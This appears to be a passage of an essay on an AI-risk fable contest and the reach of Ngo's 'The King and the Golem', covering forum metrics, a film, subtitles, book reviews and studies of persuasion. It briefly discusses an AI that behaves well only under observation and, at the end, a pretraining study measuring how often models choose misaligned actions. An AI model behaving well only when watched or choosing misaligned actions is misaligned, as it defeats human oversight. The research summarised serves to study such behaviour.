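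Another commenter expected fables to be accessible almost by default, and gave as an example Yudkowsky's story about creatures who sort pebbles into correct heaps. Dr_s doubted that a general reader could follow even that story, because it took too many concepts for granted. This prompted his warning about "utility maximizer", a term for an agent that always picks whatever scores highest by its own measure. Clear language only partly answered michel, since people can still fail to read a story that has no jargon.

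### Attention on the forums

Votes and comments give a rough idea of the interest inside the community.

| Post | Votes | Comments | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest announcement, EA Forum | 76 | About 50 | August 2026 |
| Contest results, EA Forum | 39 | None | About June 2025 |
| "The King and the Golem", LessWrong | 190 | 19 | April 2025 |
| Film of "The King and the Golem", LessWrong | 70 | None | April 2025 |

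The announcement has so many comments partly because writers posted their entries there, so the comments on the results post are a better sign of interest in the stories. Dozens of people had written stories for the contest, but nobody discussed the winners under the results.

Ngo's fable scored well on LessWrong, ranking ninth of about fifty posts on the site's *Parables & Fables* page, although his "The ants and the grasshopper", published three months earlier, scored higher, with 463 points. These scores are a poor guide to readership because only members can vote, and an established member's vote counts for more than a newcomer's. Most of the general readers Sasi had in mind would have no account, so their reading would not affect the scores.

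### The film

Rational Animations released its film of "The King and the Golem" on 8 November 2024, more than a year after Ngo posted the text. The team cut some dialogue tags, such as "said the king", but otherwise kept his wording. The channel had already animated several older favourites from LessWrong, including Scott Alexander's "The Goddess of Everything Else" and Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message". Ngo's fable had proved popular as a text before anyone paid to film it, as Wagner had recommended.

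Two published profiles of the channel give its total views but not the film's, so they allow only a rough estimate of the film's audience. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views in April 2025, five months after the film came out. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views by August 2026, an average of about 290,000 views per video. A single video of a mathematical simulation, Conway's Game of Life, accounts for 5.5 million of those views, and without it the average falls to about 245,000. The golem film may have done much better or much worse than that, but if it did about as well, far more people started watching it than are likely to have read the text on LessWrong.

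Many viewers who started the film probably did not finish it. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) assumes that the average view of a Rational Animations video covers a third of its length, based on conversations with video makers. Such averages usually combine people who leave within seconds with people who stay to the end. The golem first appears about halfway through Ngo's text, so a viewer who left after a third of the film would have seen a story about a suspicious king, with no artificial servant in it.

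Abramovitch and Austin estimated how much attention each dollar bought. For each channel, they multiplied views by video length, the share watched, and their own ratings of the audience and the message. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth per dollar, with or without the ratings. It had received about $4.4 million, and Abramovitch said it had spent more than all the other channels combined. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and disputed the figures for his own channel, thought Abramovitch and Austin had rated the Rational Animations audience too low.

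The money comes to roughly $95,000 for each of the 46 videos that vidIQ counted in April 2025, or about thirty times the contest's entire prize fund. The estimate is crude, because videos differ in length and the channel does other work too, but it shows why a contest organiser can't simply decide to animate the winners.

One clear sign that the film reached beyond the community is that VoiceTube, a Taiwanese site for people learning English, hosts Ngo's *The King and the Golem* with a full transcript and machine-made Chinese subtitles. Its users may have come for the vocabulary and come across the problem of trust by accident, which is close to what Bard had hoped a fireside story could do. But the subtitles mistranslate the golem's crucial reply about the fire test. In English its instructions "compel me otherwise", but in Chinese they compel it to use the trick the king fears, so a learner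 who relied on the subtitles would think the golem was confessing.

### The anthology, the scripts and the book

There is much less evidence that Sasi's other plans were carried out. In the results, he said that he and his colleagues would work on an anthology of stories from the Oxford retreat and others that had impressed them. There is no sign that it has appeared. He also hoped that many of the pieces written at the retreat would become public, but there is no list of them, so we can't tell how many did.

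According to the results post, "This is What Kills Us" had been pitched to Rational Animations as scripts for videos. No videos seem to have followed. Sasi had promised to link to Wales's second-place story if it became available. In mid-2025, about eighteen months later, the post still described both the story and the scripts as not yet public. Sasi may not have updated the post, and either work could have come out under another title. But readers could not reach the second-place story from the page that announced its award.

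Ngo's fable did make it into print in *The Gentle Romance*, his collection of 22 stories about AI, which the small publisher Encour Press released in December 2025. In *Book Announcement*, Ngo described most of the stories as revised versions of his best online work. He said he suspected that static text would soon stop being the best way to tell stories, and that he wanted to work out what would replace the short story.

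By May 2026 *The Gentle Romance* had 51 ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews, averaging about 4.3 stars out of five. Of the 16 people who had posted under the book, five said they had received free copies and two had not read it yet. Only one mentioned "The King and the Golem". Sasi had asked for fables, but the parable-like style of this story and one other pulled that reader out of the book. She liked the stories in which machines take control.

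The collection also had a prominent admirer outside the forums, the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In *Rewarding sci-fi book*, a recommendation in the Recomendo newsletter signed KK, he said he had found more insights per page in the collection than in any other book he had read for a long while. Deane Barker picked it up because of Kelly, but wrote in his review, *The Gentle Romance*, that he had understood almost none of the stories and felt bad about it. Barker was commenting on the whole collection, much of which is dense science fiction, and the fable is among the simpler pieces. Even so, he is the kind of reader michel had worried about in 2023, because he found the book but couldn't follow it.

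### Do such stories change minds?

Miller had told Sasi that "People think and decide based on stories they hear". If so, the stories would mostly just need to reach readers to influence them. But no experiment appears to have tested a fable of the kind Sasi asked for, so the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of text.

Tabi Ward led the closest study for her honours thesis, and her team described it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia and had each read one short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers measured participants' concern about AI risks before and after they read the story.

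Concern rose whichever story people read, and slightly more when the story had a single victim. The difference of 0.06 on the concern score was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). Readers found the single-victim stories more vivid, and the difference in concern was no longer detectable once the researchers controlled for vividness. A chart caption in the write-up reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.

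The general rise in concern is harder to interpret than the gap between versions, because everyone in the study read a story. People who answer the same questions before and after reading a frightening text may guess what the researchers expect. A comparison group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise came from the stories.

The results also apply only partly to fables. Ward's texts were controlled vignettes, first drafted with ChatGPT, and most drew on real news reports. Nobody in Ngo's story comes to harm through the golem, so it lacks the element that raised concern in Ward's experiment. It might raise less concern than a plain account of one person's bad experience with a chatbot. But Bard was not trying to raise concern, so a test suited to his aim would measure understanding, for example by asking readers a week later why a machine's good behaviour under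 observation might prove little.

A fable may also move readers without changing their opinions or what they do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on climate change, meaning that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. American parents read letters supposedly written in 2050, either by a stranger or by their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased the parents' empathy with people living in 2050, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policy or their donations to a related charity. The letter from the reader's own child worked no better than the stranger's. Many Americans made up their minds about climate policy long ago, so a story about a less familiar danger might have more effect.

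Another worry about the contest's theme is that tales of extinction could distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) offers some reassurance. The researchers showed people sets of five news headlines with their opening lines, about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and compared them with people who saw none. These "narratives" were news items, and a fable that holds someone's attention for five minutes could affect people differently.

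### What language models learn from the stories

Language models also learn from text posted online, and some researchers worry that stories about treacherous machines could teach them to behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch and varying only the text about AI. When the researchers added documents about misaligned AI, some of them science fiction, until these made up about 1% of the training text, the model chose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios, up from 45%. Choosing at random between the two options in each scenario would give 50%. In scenarios that the added documents had not covered, the rate stayed at 40%. After the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, this model behaved better than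 the one without the extra documents, although other ways of adding such text did cause a lasting rise. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 17,000 times as many as forty contest entries of the maximum length would contain. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the original 45% to 31%, which suggests that existing writing about AI has some influence, but the filter removed news and research along with fiction. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, cutting the rate to 9%. A writer who worries about training data would therefore do more good by publishing stories about trustworthy machines than by withholding a fable about a dangerous one.
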